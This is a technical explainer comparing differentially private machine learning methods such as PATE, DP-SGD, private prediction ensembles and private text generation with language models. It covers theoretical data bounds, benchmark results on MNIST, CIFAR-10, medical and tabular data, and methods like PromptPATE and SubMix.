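The table compares the formulas for d = 10, an error of 1% and an epsilon of 0.1. It omits constants and logarithms, so only the ratios are informative.

| Labels | Method | Formula | Examples |
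|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit | No privacy | d/a | 1,000 |
| Perfect fit | Soft vote | d/(εa) | 10,000 |
| Noisy | No privacy | d/a² | 100,000 |
| Noisy | Noisy average | d/(εa³) | 100,000,000 |
| Noisy | Dagan and Feldman, one rule | d/(εa²) | 1,000,000 |
| Noisy | Dagan and Feldman, relabelling | d²/(εa) + d/a² | 200,000 |
| Noisy | Lower limit for any private method | d/(εa) + d/a² | 110,000 |

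With noisy labels, a private answer can therefore need little more data than ordinary learning, but simple averaging does not achieve this. The relabelling method's data requirement still has a factor of d² where the lower bound has d, and Dagan and Feldman leave open whether that gap can be closed.

### Thresholds on a line

For some tasks, answering a query privately takes far less data than releasing a private model. One such task is learning a rule that diagnoses a disease when a blood reading is at or above some cut-off. These rules have VC dimension 1, because none of them can label a low reading positive and a higher one negative. Without privacy, a few examples on either side of the cut-off are enough to learn one.

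Publishing a cut-off with pure differential privacy takes more data when the readings are measured more finely. Suppose there are K possible cut-offs, each with a dataset in which half the readings lie just below it and are negative, and half lie exactly on it and are positive. Any other cut-off gets half of these readings wrong, so a good learner must publish the right one at least half the time. But on any dataset, some cut-off has a probability of at most 1/K of being published. Switching to the dataset for which that cut-off is right changes at most n records, which can raise the probability by a factor of at most e^(εn), so n must be at least ln(K/2)/ε. This is about 131 records for a million possible cut-offs and an epsilon of 0.1, and no amount of data is enough if there are infinitely many.

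Allowing a small delta greatly reduces the amount of data required, but the requirement still grows with log* K, the number of times one must take the logarithm of K to bring it down to 1. In base 2, log* K is 4 for K = 65,536 and only 5 for K = 2 to the power of 65,536. The requirement is still infinite for the real numbers.

A private answer avoids the problem because it only has to place one reading above or below the cut-off. Dwork and Feldman give an algorithm that also handles noisy labels. It starts a counter at zero and goes through the training readings in increasing order, up to the queried one. It adds 1 for each positive label and subtracts 1 for each negative one, keeping the counter between an upper and a lower limit. It then answers "positive" with odds of e^(ε × counter/2). Replacing one record changes the counter by at most 2, and so changes the odds by a factor of at most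 e^ε.

When the counter is at zero, the answer is 50–50, so answers for the lowest readings are unreliable. Below the true cut-off most labels are negative, so the counter soon falls to its lower limit. Above the cut-off it climbs to its upper limit, and answers are unreliable again until it gets there. For a = 5% and an epsilon of 0.1, about 8,900 examples guarantee an expected error of at most 1.105 times the sum of the best cut-off's error and 5%, regardless of the number of possible readings.

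The gap is similar for high-dimensional models. For a broad group of convex regression problems with p weights, Dwork and Feldman's method needs about 1/(εa²) examples to give a private answer, whatever p is. Releasing a model takes about p times as many examples with pure differential privacy, or √p times as many with a small delta. For 10,000 weights, that is 10,000 or 100 times as many.

### Paying only for close votes

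These results all concern a single answer, but a service or a student needs many. Under ordinary composition, the number of teachers must grow with roughly the square root of the number of queries. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta, 2018) replaces the number of queries in this relationship with the number of close votes. PATE's confident aggregator also declines to answer when the vote is close, but every check and every answer adds to its privacy loss.

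The method first computes the distance to instability, the number of records that can change before one more could alter the winning label. If 250 teachers vote 200 to 50, then 75 switched votes would produce a tie, so the distance is 74. To answer a query, the system adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the distance. If the result exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε, the system publishes the exact majority label. Otherwise, it declines to answer. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the threshold is 11.5.

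The privacy proof has two cases. If a neighbouring dataset gives the same winner, only the decision to answer can reveal anything, and the noise protects that decision because one record changes the distance by at most 1. If it gives a different winner, the distance is zero on both datasets, and the noise lifts it over the threshold with probability at most delta.

For a long series of queries, Bassily and colleagues add the sparse vector technique, which also puts noise on the threshold and keeps the same noisy threshold until a query fails. Each query's distance is at most 1 lower on a neighbouring dataset, so lowering the threshold by 1 would let every query in an unbroken run of passes pass again. The privacy loss from that shift is the same however many queries are in the run. Each failure adds a further loss, after which the system draws a new noisy threshold, and it stops after T failures.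 The noise therefore has to grow with √T rather than with the square root of the number of queries.

Bassily and colleagues calculate the distance as the vote gap minus 1, but a switched vote changes the gap by 2, so their noise is half as large as it should be. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) correct this in *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* by using half the gap.

### From answers to a student

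Accurate teachers produce few close votes. If each teacher makes at most 100 mistakes on 10,000 queries, then a third or more of the teachers can be wrong on at most 300 queries, because each such query adds at least a third of a mistake per teacher on average. So T can be about three times the number of mistakes one teacher makes.

This leads to a bound on the data needed for a student. In the perfect-fit case with a fixed epsilon, the argument of Bassily and colleagues goes as follows:

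1. The student trains on N = d/a² auxiliary examples. It needs as many as for noisy labels, because the teachers' answers contain mistakes.
2. The teachers are wrong on a fraction *a* of these, so T is about aN, or d/a.
3. The number of teachers must grow with √T, or √(d/a).
4. Each teacher needs d/a private examples, so the total is (d/a)^(3/2).

Ordinary learning needs d/a examples, so privacy multiplies the requirement by √(d/a). With d = 10 and an error of 1%, this is a factor of about 32. Unlike a privately trained model, the student can learn any class with a finite VC dimension, including thresholds on the real line. The auxiliary examples, which are not private, make this possible by showing where typical cases lie.

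The constants are too large for practical use. For 10,000 queries with T = 300, an epsilon of 1, a delta of 10⁻⁵ and a 5% chance of failure, Bassily and colleagues' formula requires about 229,000 teachers, whereas PATE works with 250. Liu and colleagues used PATE's simpler Gaussian noise in their own experiments because it performed better than the sparse vector technique on datasets of realistic size.

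### Agreeing on the best rule instead of the truth

With noisy labels, the student bound rises to d^(3/2)/a^(5/2), and it no longer guarantees that the student's error approaches the best rule's error. In the version that Liu and colleagues prove, the student's error can be up to 13 times the best rule's, plus a term that shrinks with more data. If the best rule is wrong in more than 1 case in 26, the bound is above 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. Yet PATE's students came within about 2 percentage points of non-private models that were wrong on 7% of house numbers and 15% of census records.

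Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that teachers need to agree only on the best rule, not on the true labels. They will do so if few cases are close to a coin flip, an assumption called the Tsybakov noise condition. For example, if the best possible rule belongs to the class but a fixed 40% of labels are wrong at random, well-trained teachers still converge on that rule, and their labels fit it almost perfectly. The student then needs d/a auxiliary examples instead of d/a². This lowers T to about d and the private data needed to d^(3/2)/(εa). At an error of 1%, that is a tenth of the private data and a hundredth of the auxiliary data in the earlier bound.

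Without such a condition, more data may never help. Liu and colleagues give an example with four equally common cases, all truly positive, and three possible rules. Each rule gets the first case and a different one of the other three right, so all three rules have an error of 50%. Teachers trained on separate data pick among the rules at random. Only about a third of them then label each of the last three cases correctly, so the majority vote is wrong 75% of the time.

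Voting can also greatly reduce error. If each of 250 independent teachers has at least a 60% chance of being right on every case, the majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time.

The same paper also studies active learning, in which the student chooses its queries. The student tracks which rules remain plausible and requests labels only where they disagree. With ordinary Gaussian noise, this achieves nearly the same bound as the sparse vector technique, apart from a factor that measures how quickly the disagreement shrinks. Liu and colleagues tested it with linear models on three datasets, limiting queries to 30% of the number of auxiliary examples. They report significantly better accuracy than standard PATE at the same or lower privacy loss.

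### Answering without end

A service without a student eventually exhausts its privacy budget. In *Private Everlasting Prediction*, Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a service could continue forever, and proved that if it relies only on its original training data, it needs as much data as a private model does. A user could query every possible input many times and keep one answer at random for each, producing a complete model that is about as accurate as the service and, by post-processing, just as private. For thresholds on the real line, no finite amount of data is enough to train such a model.

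Their solution is to train new teachers on the queries. The system splits its labelled data among teachers and answers each query by private vote, and again it is mainly the close votes that use up the privacy budget. When the round ends, the system relabels the queries so that a single rule fits all the labels, then trains the next set of teachers on them. A round that starts with s examples can answer about (s/d)² queries. This is more than s if s is larger than d², so each round leaves more data than the last. The first dataset therefore needs about d² examples, however many queries follow.

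Later answers now depend on earlier queries, which may be sensitive. Naor and colleagues extend the privacy guarantee to the queries, so that the answers everyone else sees must reveal little about any one query. This guarantee holds even against an attacker who chooses the queries, but the answers are accurate only if the queries come from the same distribution as the training data.

The result is far from practical. The relabelling step has no efficient algorithm in general, although one exists for thresholds. The proof also uses a constant above 10 billion, and its formula requires more than a trillion starting examples even when d is 1.

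### Teachers that learn in stages

A developer can learn a class and publish the result as a private model, with a small delta and no public data, exactly when the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts one example at a time. It is never smaller than the VC dimension. For thresholds with K possible values, it is about log₂ K, because the adversary can keep halving the range that contains the cut-off.

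*Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) gives an ensemble method for the case where some rule fits the data perfectly. The method publishes such a model from about ℓ⁵/(εa) examples, where ℓ is the Littlestone dimension. The best earlier general method the paper cites needed ℓ⁶/(εa²).

Most ensembles combine teachers only after training, but this method coordinates them during training, in stages. At each stage, a teacher keeps all the rules whose error on its own part of the data is below a limit. If enough teachers support a common rule, the system privately picks one and publishes it. If not, every teacher lowers its limit slightly. Because the parts are random samples of the same data, a rule that passes one teacher's new limit will almost certainly have passed every teacher's old one. Each teacher therefore almost certainly excludes every rule that any teacher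 had excluded at the previous stage, without seeing the others' data. The process needs at most about ℓ stages.

The bound grows quickly with ℓ. For thresholds with a million possible values, ℓ is about 20, and ℓ⁵ is 3.2 million even before dividing by εa. Methods designed for thresholds need far less data. Lyu does not expect the bound to be the best possible.

### Assumptions that real data break

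The privacy guarantees in these theorems hold for any data, apart from the error in the distance formula. The accuracy guarantees depend on conditions that often fail:

- **A perfect rule.** The lowest bounds require one, but doctors disagree about diagnoses, and many of PATE's Glyph images had wrong labels. The Tsybakov condition tolerates random errors but still fails if many cases are truly ambiguous.
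- **Identically distributed data.** The proofs treat every teacher's data as a random sample from one population. Hospitals with different patients would produce more close votes, and the method of Bassily and colleagues would reach its limit of T failures and stop early.
- **Representative auxiliary examples.** The student's error bound applies only to cases like those the teachers labelled. If the public scans come mostly from healthy volunteers, it says little about the student's accuracy on patients.
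- **A modest VC dimension.** A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least comparable to its number of weights. For the 70,000-weight MNIST network described earlier, d/a at an error of 1% is about 7 million examples, yet networks reach that accuracy with 60,000. The theory overestimates what they need even without privacy, so it cannot predict how many teachers a dataset of images can support.

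## Which design is more accurate at the same level of privacy?

On an easy task such as reading handwritten digits, PATE and DP-SGD are about equally accurate. On harder tasks, DP-SGD has improved so much since 2016 that early comparisons are out of date. In newer comparisons, one method often starts from a better model. The result also depends on how many queries the system must answer and how its developer calculates epsilon.

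### The first comparison

Papernot and colleagues reported that their PATE student model was 98.0% accurate on MNIST at an epsilon of 2.04. Earlier the same year, Abadi and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy for DP-SGD at an epsilon of 8. The comparison was unequal, although PATE appeared more accurate and far more private.

PATE's student learned from 9,000 unlabelled images, while the DP-SGD model had no auxiliary data. The DP-SGD model was also a simpler network, which reached 98.3% without privacy, compared with 99.2% for PATE's baseline. Adding privacy lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both methods, 1.3 percentage points for DP-SGD and 1.2 for PATE. The epsilons are not comparable either, because DP-SGD's 8 is a worst-case figure and PATE's 2.04 is data-dependent. PATE's worst-case equivalent is about 3.6.

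A 2025 DP-SGD result allows a fairer comparison. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Bao and Bindschaedler trained a modern image network on MNIST 500 times at each of several epsilons. Its average accuracy was 96.8% at an epsilon of 1, 98.3% at 4 and 98.5% at 8, compared with 99.2% without privacy. PATE's 98.0% comes from 1,000 test images, so its standard error is about 0.4 points. The 2018 version of PATE reached 98.5%, with a worst-case epsilon of 3.2 to 4.8 depending on when the developer planned to stop. These results show no clear difference in accuracy at similar worst-case epsilons, though PATE still needed the extra images.

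### Paying for every answer

Van der Maaten and Hannun compared five methods for a service that answers a fixed number of queries. Output perturbation, DP-SGD and loss perturbation (their name for objective perturbation) make the model itself private. The other two protect only the answers. Prediction sensitivity trains one model without privacy and adds noise to its scores for each query. The ensemble method trains many models on separate data and answers with Dwork and Feldman's soft majority vote.

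On MNIST, all the models were linear, and the ensemble had 256 of them, each trained on about 234 images. With epsilon at 1 and delta at zero, the ensemble was the most accurate method for small numbers of queries, but loss perturbation overtook it at about 80 queries. With delta at 10⁻⁵, loss perturbation and DP-SGD did at least as well as the ensemble for any number of queries. Prediction sensitivity did poorly throughout.

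The ensemble is less accurate because it divides its privacy budget among the answers. With 80 queries and delta at zero, each answer gets an epsilon of 1/80, and the ensemble picks each digit with probability proportional to exp(votes/80). If all 256 models agree, their digit has a weight of e^3.2, or 24.5, and the other nine digits each have a weight of 1. The ensemble then returns the unanimous answer only 73% of the time.

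Allowing a small delta helps the ensemble, because advanced composition lets each answer use more of the privacy budget. For 100 queries, this raises the chance of giving a unanimous answer from 59% to 95%. But the private training methods benefit from it too.

The published comparison is also slightly biased toward the ensemble. The weights for 80 queries should be exp(votes/160), according to the soft-vote formula given earlier. With this correction, loss perturbation would overtake the ensemble at about 40 queries instead of 80.

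Van der Maaten and Hannun also tested DP-SGD and the ensemble on CIFAR-10 with a deeper network, ResNet-20. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD became more accurate than the ensemble at about five queries. This early crossover is largely due to the ensemble having only 16 models. When all 16 agree, the ensemble has a 73% chance of returning their answer at five queries, the same chance that a 256-model ensemble has at 80 queries. Even at an epsilon of 5, the better method was at least 30% less accurate than the non-private network, which reached 86.6%.

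The study is good evidence against answering many queries with a simple private vote, but it does not test PATE. The study's ensemble had no student model, so every answer used some of the privacy budget, and it did not use data-dependent accounting. Van der Maaten and Hannun suggest that accounting like PATE's might improve the ensemble's results.

They also found that the ensemble did relatively well with small training sets and gained less from larger ones, which contained up to a million generated digits. However, they kept the ensemble at 256 models, even though more data would have allowed more models.

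Better privacy accounting can keep private prediction competitive over many more queries. In *Private Prediction Strikes Back!*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) answer each query with a vote among similar training records instead of among trained teachers. Each record uses up its privacy budget only on queries it helps to answer, and the system drops it when that budget runs out. On CIFAR-10, at an epsilon of 1, this method was more accurate than DP-SGD when it answered fewer than 2,000 queries. Both methods used image features from a model pretrained on public data.

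The advantage was larger when the data changed often. Zhu and colleagues tuned every method to 96% accuracy on 2,000 queries and compared the privacy loss. DP-SGD needed an epsilon of 1.5 if it trained once, but 6.2 if the developer had to retrain it after every 100 queries. The nearest-neighbour method needed 2.0. It was slower, taking 0.25 seconds per query, compared with 0.16 for DP-SGD with retraining and 0.008 without.

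*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) still describes private prediction as less accurate in practice than the best private training. But it counts PATE with a student as private learning, so this applies only to services that add noise to each answer.

They also propose improving both designs with software that calculates how far each weight in a model could move if a few training records changed. The developer can then set the noise for the actual dataset instead of the worst possible one. At small epsilons, their private training method was significantly more accurate than DP-SGD on MNIST and on film reviews. However, they used the same settings for both methods, and DP-SGD might do better with settings chosen for it. Their method also works for fewer kinds of model than DP-SGD.

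### Accuracy on rare classes

A model can have high average accuracy and still fail on a small group. Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *DP-SGD vs PATE* with an MNIST training set that had 500 images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of each other digit. They trained a small convolutional network with DP-SGD and with PATE, using 50 teachers for PATE, at epsilons of 0.5, 5 and 15, and repeated each test five times.

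PATE's accuracy on eights was about twice that of DP-SGD or higher at each epsilon, and it varied less between runs. Uniyal and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD's noise masks the gradients from a small group at every update, while PATE trains its teachers without noise. Teachers trained on different images may also make different mistakes, which a vote can correct.

This advantage depends on the number of teachers. With 50 teachers, each gets about ten examples of the digit eight, and with 250, each gets two. Uniyal and colleagues found that ten teachers worked best and that accuracy on eights was close to zero with 250. A small ensemble helps the rare class but tolerates less noise, so a developer may have to choose between accuracy for a minority and a low epsilon.

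Their results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, did not show the same advantage. The training set had 2,500 eights and up to 5,000 images of each other digit, yet both methods classified fewer than 5% of the eights correctly at epsilons of 5 and 8, while random guessing would get 10%. A class with half as many images as the others should not be so hard to learn, so the cause may be a problem with the training rather than privacy.

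The MNIST result is only suggestive because it covers one digit with only 100 test images. PATE again had auxiliary data that DP-SGD lacked. Uniyal and colleagues do not report delta or explain how they calculated PATE's epsilon, so the two methods may not have had equally strong privacy guarantees.

### What DP-SGD achieves now

Results on CIFAR-10 show how much DP-SGD has improved. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used it to reach 81.4% accuracy at an epsilon of 8 without pretraining. They used very large batches and several altered copies of each image, such as flipped or shifted versions. They averaged the gradients of an image's copies before clipping, so each image still had only one clipped gradient and the copies did not weaken its privacy.

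The table gives their results as listed in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026), along with the results Bao and Bindschaedler got when they repeated the method with different software.

| Epsilon | Published accuracy | Repeated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 62.9% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 69.5% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 78.7% |

Private-kNN, the variant of PATE in which training records vote directly, reached 70.8% accuracy at an epsilon of 2.92. Published DP-SGD results suggest similar accuracy at that epsilon, but Private-kNN also used part of CIFAR-10 as unlabelled auxiliary data.

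Pretraining removes most of the remaining loss in accuracy. Bao and Bindschaedler fine-tuned a large network pretrained on ImageNet. It averaged 97.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1, compared with 98.3% without privacy. The earlier objections to pretraining on ImageNet also apply to this result.

Two methods with the same epsilon can protect privacy unequally, which a table of accuracies and epsilons alone would not show. The 2026 paper's method reached 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD, but by the paper's own account DP-SGD's protection is strictly stronger.

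*VaultGemma* tests DP-SGD at a much larger scale and compares the resulting model with two non-private models, GPT-2 from 2019 and Gemma 3 1B, a recent model of similar size.

| Test | VaultGemma | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 51.1% | 71.3% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 47.9% | 61.0% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 6.0% | 39.8% |

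Even at this scale, privacy greatly reduced accuracy. VaultGemma answered fewer than a third as many general knowledge questions correctly as Gemma 3 did. But it showed no sign of memorising its training data. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model sometimes did.

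In medicine, the loss of accuracy varies a lot between tasks. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, that models can remain clinically acceptable at an epsilon of about 10, particularly for medical images, but often become much less accurate at about 1, especially with small or varied datasets.

In one study of abdominal CT scans, the AUC was 99.7% without privacy, 99.3% at an epsilon of 8 and 92% at 0.5. For chest X-rays, the AUC fell from 90% to 87% and 84% at similar epsilons. In a study of skin photographs, accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at an epsilon of 10, and to about 43% at 3. The epsilons at which medical models work well are therefore often too high for a strong formal guarantee. Few of the studies checked for fairness, and several of those that did found that privacy widened the gaps between groups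 of patients.

### How many improvements hold up?

Bao and Bindschaedler also tested how reliable published gains in private training are. They chose 11 recent image-recognition methods that use DP-SGD and claimed record results. Their results were consistent with all 11 papers in the original settings, but only seven methods fully delivered the claimed improvements with other datasets or networks.

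The count of seven may be too high, because it includes a method that fine-tunes a small selection of a network's weights. This method worked on the three datasets in the original paper, but on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, it reached only 43% accuracy, compared with 81% for fine-tuning the last layer.

Large batches and altered copies of each image were among the most reliable ways to improve accuracy, while new ways of clipping gradients made little difference. Some methods helped only at certain epsilons. On CIFAR-10, hand-designed image features reached 60.9% accuracy at an epsilon of 1, compared with 56.8% for the method with altered copies. At an epsilon of 8, the method with altered copies was more accurate, reaching 78.7% compared with 72.4% for hand-designed features.

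Small differences in accuracy are hard to interpret because accuracy varies by chance between training runs. When Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same network 500 times on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 4, its accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 63.5%. They also simulated a researcher who runs one method ten times, reports the best three runs as a "new" method, and compares them with three random runs of the same method. One common check treats a difference as an improvement if it exceeds the combined standard deviations of the two results. This check found a false improvement in 36% to 40% of the simulations with private training, and a paired t-test did so in 15% to 19%.

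Tuning is another weakness. Bao and Bindschaedler judged that only three of the 11 papers accounted for the privacy loss from searching for good training settings, so some published epsilons may be too low. Comparisons with ensembles have the same problem, because van der Maaten and Hannun ignored the privacy loss from tuning, and Papernot and colleagues chose some of PATE's settings with full knowledge of the votes.

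Bao and Bindschaedler's results suggest that a lead of one or two percentage points is weak evidence that either design is more accurate, unless the runs are repeated many times. They did not test PATE, so their results do not show whether its gains are more reliable.

### Recent direct comparisons

PATE's clearest recent win is on small tables of data. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model called TabPFN, which predicts from labelled examples in its input without further training. Each teacher is a copy of TabPFN with a different part of the private records as its examples. The teachers label invented records instead of public data, and the values in these records come from the possible range of each column. The student is another copy of TabPFN that uses the labelled records as its examples.

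The table shows average balanced accuracy on five datasets of 748 to 5,404 records, where guessing would give 50%. Without privacy, TabPFN reached 76.7%.

| Method | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Private vote on every query | 52.6% | 61.3% |
| PATE with real unlabelled records (PromptPATE) | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| PATE with invented records (TabPATE) | 55.6% | 71.2% |

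The DP-SGD figures are weak evidence against private training. PATE's teachers started from a pretrained model, while DP-SGD trained a separate network for each task on a few hundred or thousand records. The paper also reports identical averages and spreads for DP-SGD and two unrelated methods. This could be a reporting error, or all three methods may have failed in the same way.

The comparison between the voting methods is more informative because they all used the same pretrained model. At an epsilon of 10, using the privacy budget to train a student with invented records gave 71.2% accuracy, while using it to answer queries directly gave 61.3%. This supports the view that PATE can be more accurate than van der Maaten and Hannun's ensemble, which had no student.

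The evidence on synthetic data conflicts. The preprint of the medical review by Mohammadi and colleagues cites a study in which GANs trained with PATE often balanced privacy and usefulness better than those trained with DP-SGD. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) cites a 2023 study that found significantly better results with private training.

Errors in PATE-GAN make such comparisons even harder to trust. Besides the coding errors described earlier, PATE-GAN's basic privacy formula lacks a factor of 2 that appears in PATE's, as Ganev and colleagues point out. An ensemble and a DP-SGD model with the same reported epsilon may therefore have quite different privacy guarantees.

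### When each design does better

A fair test would give both designs the same pretrained model and the same auxiliary data, since DP-SGD can also use unlabelled images, for example to learn features before training on the private data. The test would also report worst-case epsilons for both, account for tuning and repeat each run many times. None of these comparisons does all of this, so they support conclusions about particular conditions better than they support an overall ranking.

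PATE is most promising when each teacher has enough data to learn the task and the developer has plenty of unlabelled examples that resemble the private data. MNIST meets both conditions. CIFAR-10 is harder because dividing its 50,000 training images among 250 teachers would give each only 20 images per class, too few to learn from without pretraining. A good pretrained model can make such small amounts of data sufficient, as the small tables of data suggest. An ensemble without a student can still suit a service that answers tens of queries. For thousands of queries or frequently changing data, the best evidence for private prediction comes from nearest-neighbour methods rather than trained teachers.

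DP-SGD is still the natural choice for a developer with one dataset and no similar auxiliary data. Its advantage grows when the task is too hard to learn from a small part of the data, provided the developer has enough compute for large batches.

With little data and a strict epsilon, both designs may be too inaccurate to be useful. On the small tables, the best private method reached only 61.3% at an epsilon of 1, and it needed real unlabelled records. A clinic in this position may gain more from collecting data with other clinics than from switching between PATE and DP-SGD.

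## Does the ensemble approach work for language models and other prompted models?

Ensembles work well when a language model only has to choose a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Generating text is harder because a single reply can require hundreds of private answers. Methods for generating longer texts need large batches of private records, rely heavily on a public model, or give a weaker guarantee than differential privacy.

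### Two obstacles to writing text

A language model writes one token at a time, so every token the teachers choose is a separate query. Suppose 250 teachers choose each token by PATE's vote with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 40. At a delta of 10⁻⁵, one reply of 250 tokens has a worst-case epsilon of 2.8. Epsilon rises to 10 after ten such replies and to 42 after a hundred.

The other obstacle is that several next words may be equally good. After "The patient complained of", the teachers' votes might split evenly between "pain", "fever", "nausea", "fatigue" and "dizziness". None of these is wrong, but PATE treats the split as a close vote, so answering uses more of the privacy budget, and the confident aggregator usually returns no answer.

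The noise could also make a nonsensical token win the vote. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the vote adds noise to each token's count. At a standard deviation of 40, the largest noise value is typically about 170 votes, so a sensible word with 50 votes would almost always lose to a random token with none.

### Prompts as teachers

Training hundreds of language models is expensive, but a developer can create teachers without training by using in-context learning. The model sees a few worked examples in its prompt and follows the pattern, with no change to its weights. The developer can give one model 200 prompts, each containing different private examples, and treat each prompt as a teacher. PATE's proof still applies because each private record affects only one teacher. The developer needs only ordinary access to the model, which can belong to another company.

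Private examples in a prompt need protection because the model's outputs can reveal which examples were used. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) put one private example in the prompt of a version of GPT-3, then tried to identify it by checking how much probability the model gave to the correct label of each candidate text. The attack had an average AUC of 0.84 on a task of sorting encyclopedia entries by topic.

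Duan and colleagues' defence, PromptPATE, used 200 teachers with one private example each. The teachers labelled up to 500 public texts through the confident aggregator. The researchers then chose the labelled text that worked best as an example for classifying the others. A prompt containing that text is the student, and anyone can use it without further privacy loss.

The table shows the accuracy of the student prompts. The public texts came either from the same dataset as the private examples or from a different one.

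| Task | No examples | Student, same dataset | Student, different dataset | Non-private example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 76.3% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 93.8% |
| News topics | 62.0% | 71.7% | 67.9% | 78.2% |
| Question topics | 40.7% | 52.8% | 50.9% | 58.7% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 44.2% | 80.3% | 74.6% | 85.6% |
| Film reviews, larger model | 82.0% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 95.2% |

The reported epsilons are between 0.145 and 0.3 at a delta of 10⁻⁶. They are much lower than PATE's epsilons on images, partly because a prompt needs few labels. On the encyclopedia task, accuracy levelled off after about 100 queries.

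The epsilons are also data-dependent, and the teachers agreed strongly. With noise of standard deviation 40, for example, 100 labels would have a worst-case epsilon of 1.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that the teachers agreed because they were all the same model with different prompts. If so, many of their votes may reflect the model's earlier training rather than the private examples.

The results also don't show how much the private data helped, because the comparison without private data used a prompt with no examples. A public text labelled by the model itself might have produced some of the same improvement, just by showing the model the format of the task.

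### Mixing private models with a public one

PromptPATE's teachers choose from a short list of labels. *SubMix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) generates text instead, and replaces the vote with a weighted average of probabilities. It fine-tunes copies of GPT-2 on private text and mixes their predictions with those of the original, public GPT-2.

SubMix divides the private text into parts, usually eight, and fine-tunes two models on separate halves of each part. If the two models give similar probabilities for the next token, their prediction probably doesn't depend on one person's text, and SubMix gives them a large weight. If they differ, it gives more weight to the public model. It then samples a token from the mixed probabilities without adding noise.

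For each token, SubMix also calculates how much removing each part would change the probabilities, and deducts that amount from the part's privacy budget. When any part's budget runs out, SubMix uses only the public model.

Ginart and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. On Wikipedia text, the public model's perplexity was 37.5, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 20.0. SubMix reached 26.9 when answering 1,024 queries, about two pages of text. This is 61% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, although Ginart and colleagues report nearly 75%.

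SubMix's reported epsilon of 2 is a Rényi privacy loss at order 2, which under the usual conversion gives an epsilon of 13.5 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Its guarantee is also weaker than differential privacy because it compares the actual dataset only with versions missing one of its parts, whereas differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets.

At the same nominal privacy level, DP-SGD and two kinds of noisy ensemble, including PATE's Gaussian vote, did no better than the public model, even for a single token. But those methods provided the stronger, standard privacy guarantee.

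PMixED, a later method, does provide standard differential privacy. According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026), PMixED moves each fine-tuned model's probabilities towards the public model's until the difference is below a fixed limit, then averages the results and samples a token. It also uses a random subset of the models for each token, which lowers the privacy loss.

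In the original experiments, PMixED had 80 models and included each with a probability of 3% at each token. An average of 2.4 models therefore contributed to each token, and about 9% of tokens came from the public model alone. The reported perplexity was 17.3% below the public model's. The total privacy budget is fixed in advance, so planning for more tokens means using less private information for each.

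### Letting random sampling provide the noise

Language models normally choose tokens at random, and this randomness can itself protect privacy. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) used this randomness to write artificial versions of private texts. Anyone can then use the artificial texts, for example to train another model, without further privacy loss.

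A language model gives every possible next token a score. The method limits and combines these scores as follows:

1. Divide the private texts into fixed, disjoint batches. Put each text in its own prompt, which asks the model to write something similar.
2. Run the model on every prompt in a batch to get scores for the next token.
3. Shift each prompt's scores so that the highest equals c, then raise any score below −c to −c.
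4. Add up the clipped scores and divide by the expected batch size, s.
5. Pick a token with probability proportional to exp(average score / τ), where τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more random.
6. Add the token to every prompt in the batch and repeat.

Suppose the only possible tokens are "fever", "cough" and "rash", and scores are listed in that order. There are three prompts, c is 2 and τ is 1.

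| Prompt | Original scores | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4, 0) | (2, 1, −2) |
| 2 | (3, 4, 1) | (1, 2, −1) |
| 3 | (9, 2, 1) | (2, −2, −2) |
| Average | | (1.67, 0.33, −1.67) |

The exponentials of the averages are 5.29, 1.40 and 0.19, which normalize to probabilities of 77%, 20% and 3%. Without the third prompt, the sums are (3, 3, −3). Dividing by the expected batch size of 3 gives averages of (1, 1, −1) and probabilities of 47%, 47% and 6%. Removing the prompt raises the probability of "cough" from 20% to 47%, a factor of about 2.3.

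Removing one prompt changes each token's average score by at most c/s, or 0.67 here. In the worst case, one token's score falls by this much while all the others rise by it, so a token's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2c/(sτ)), which is 3.8 in this example. Choosing a token this way is the exponential mechanism, with tokens ranked by their average scores.

The method also deals with the second obstacle. If half the prompts favour "fever" and half favour "cough", each word has a good chance of being chosen, and the privacy loss is the same as if all the prompts favoured the same word.

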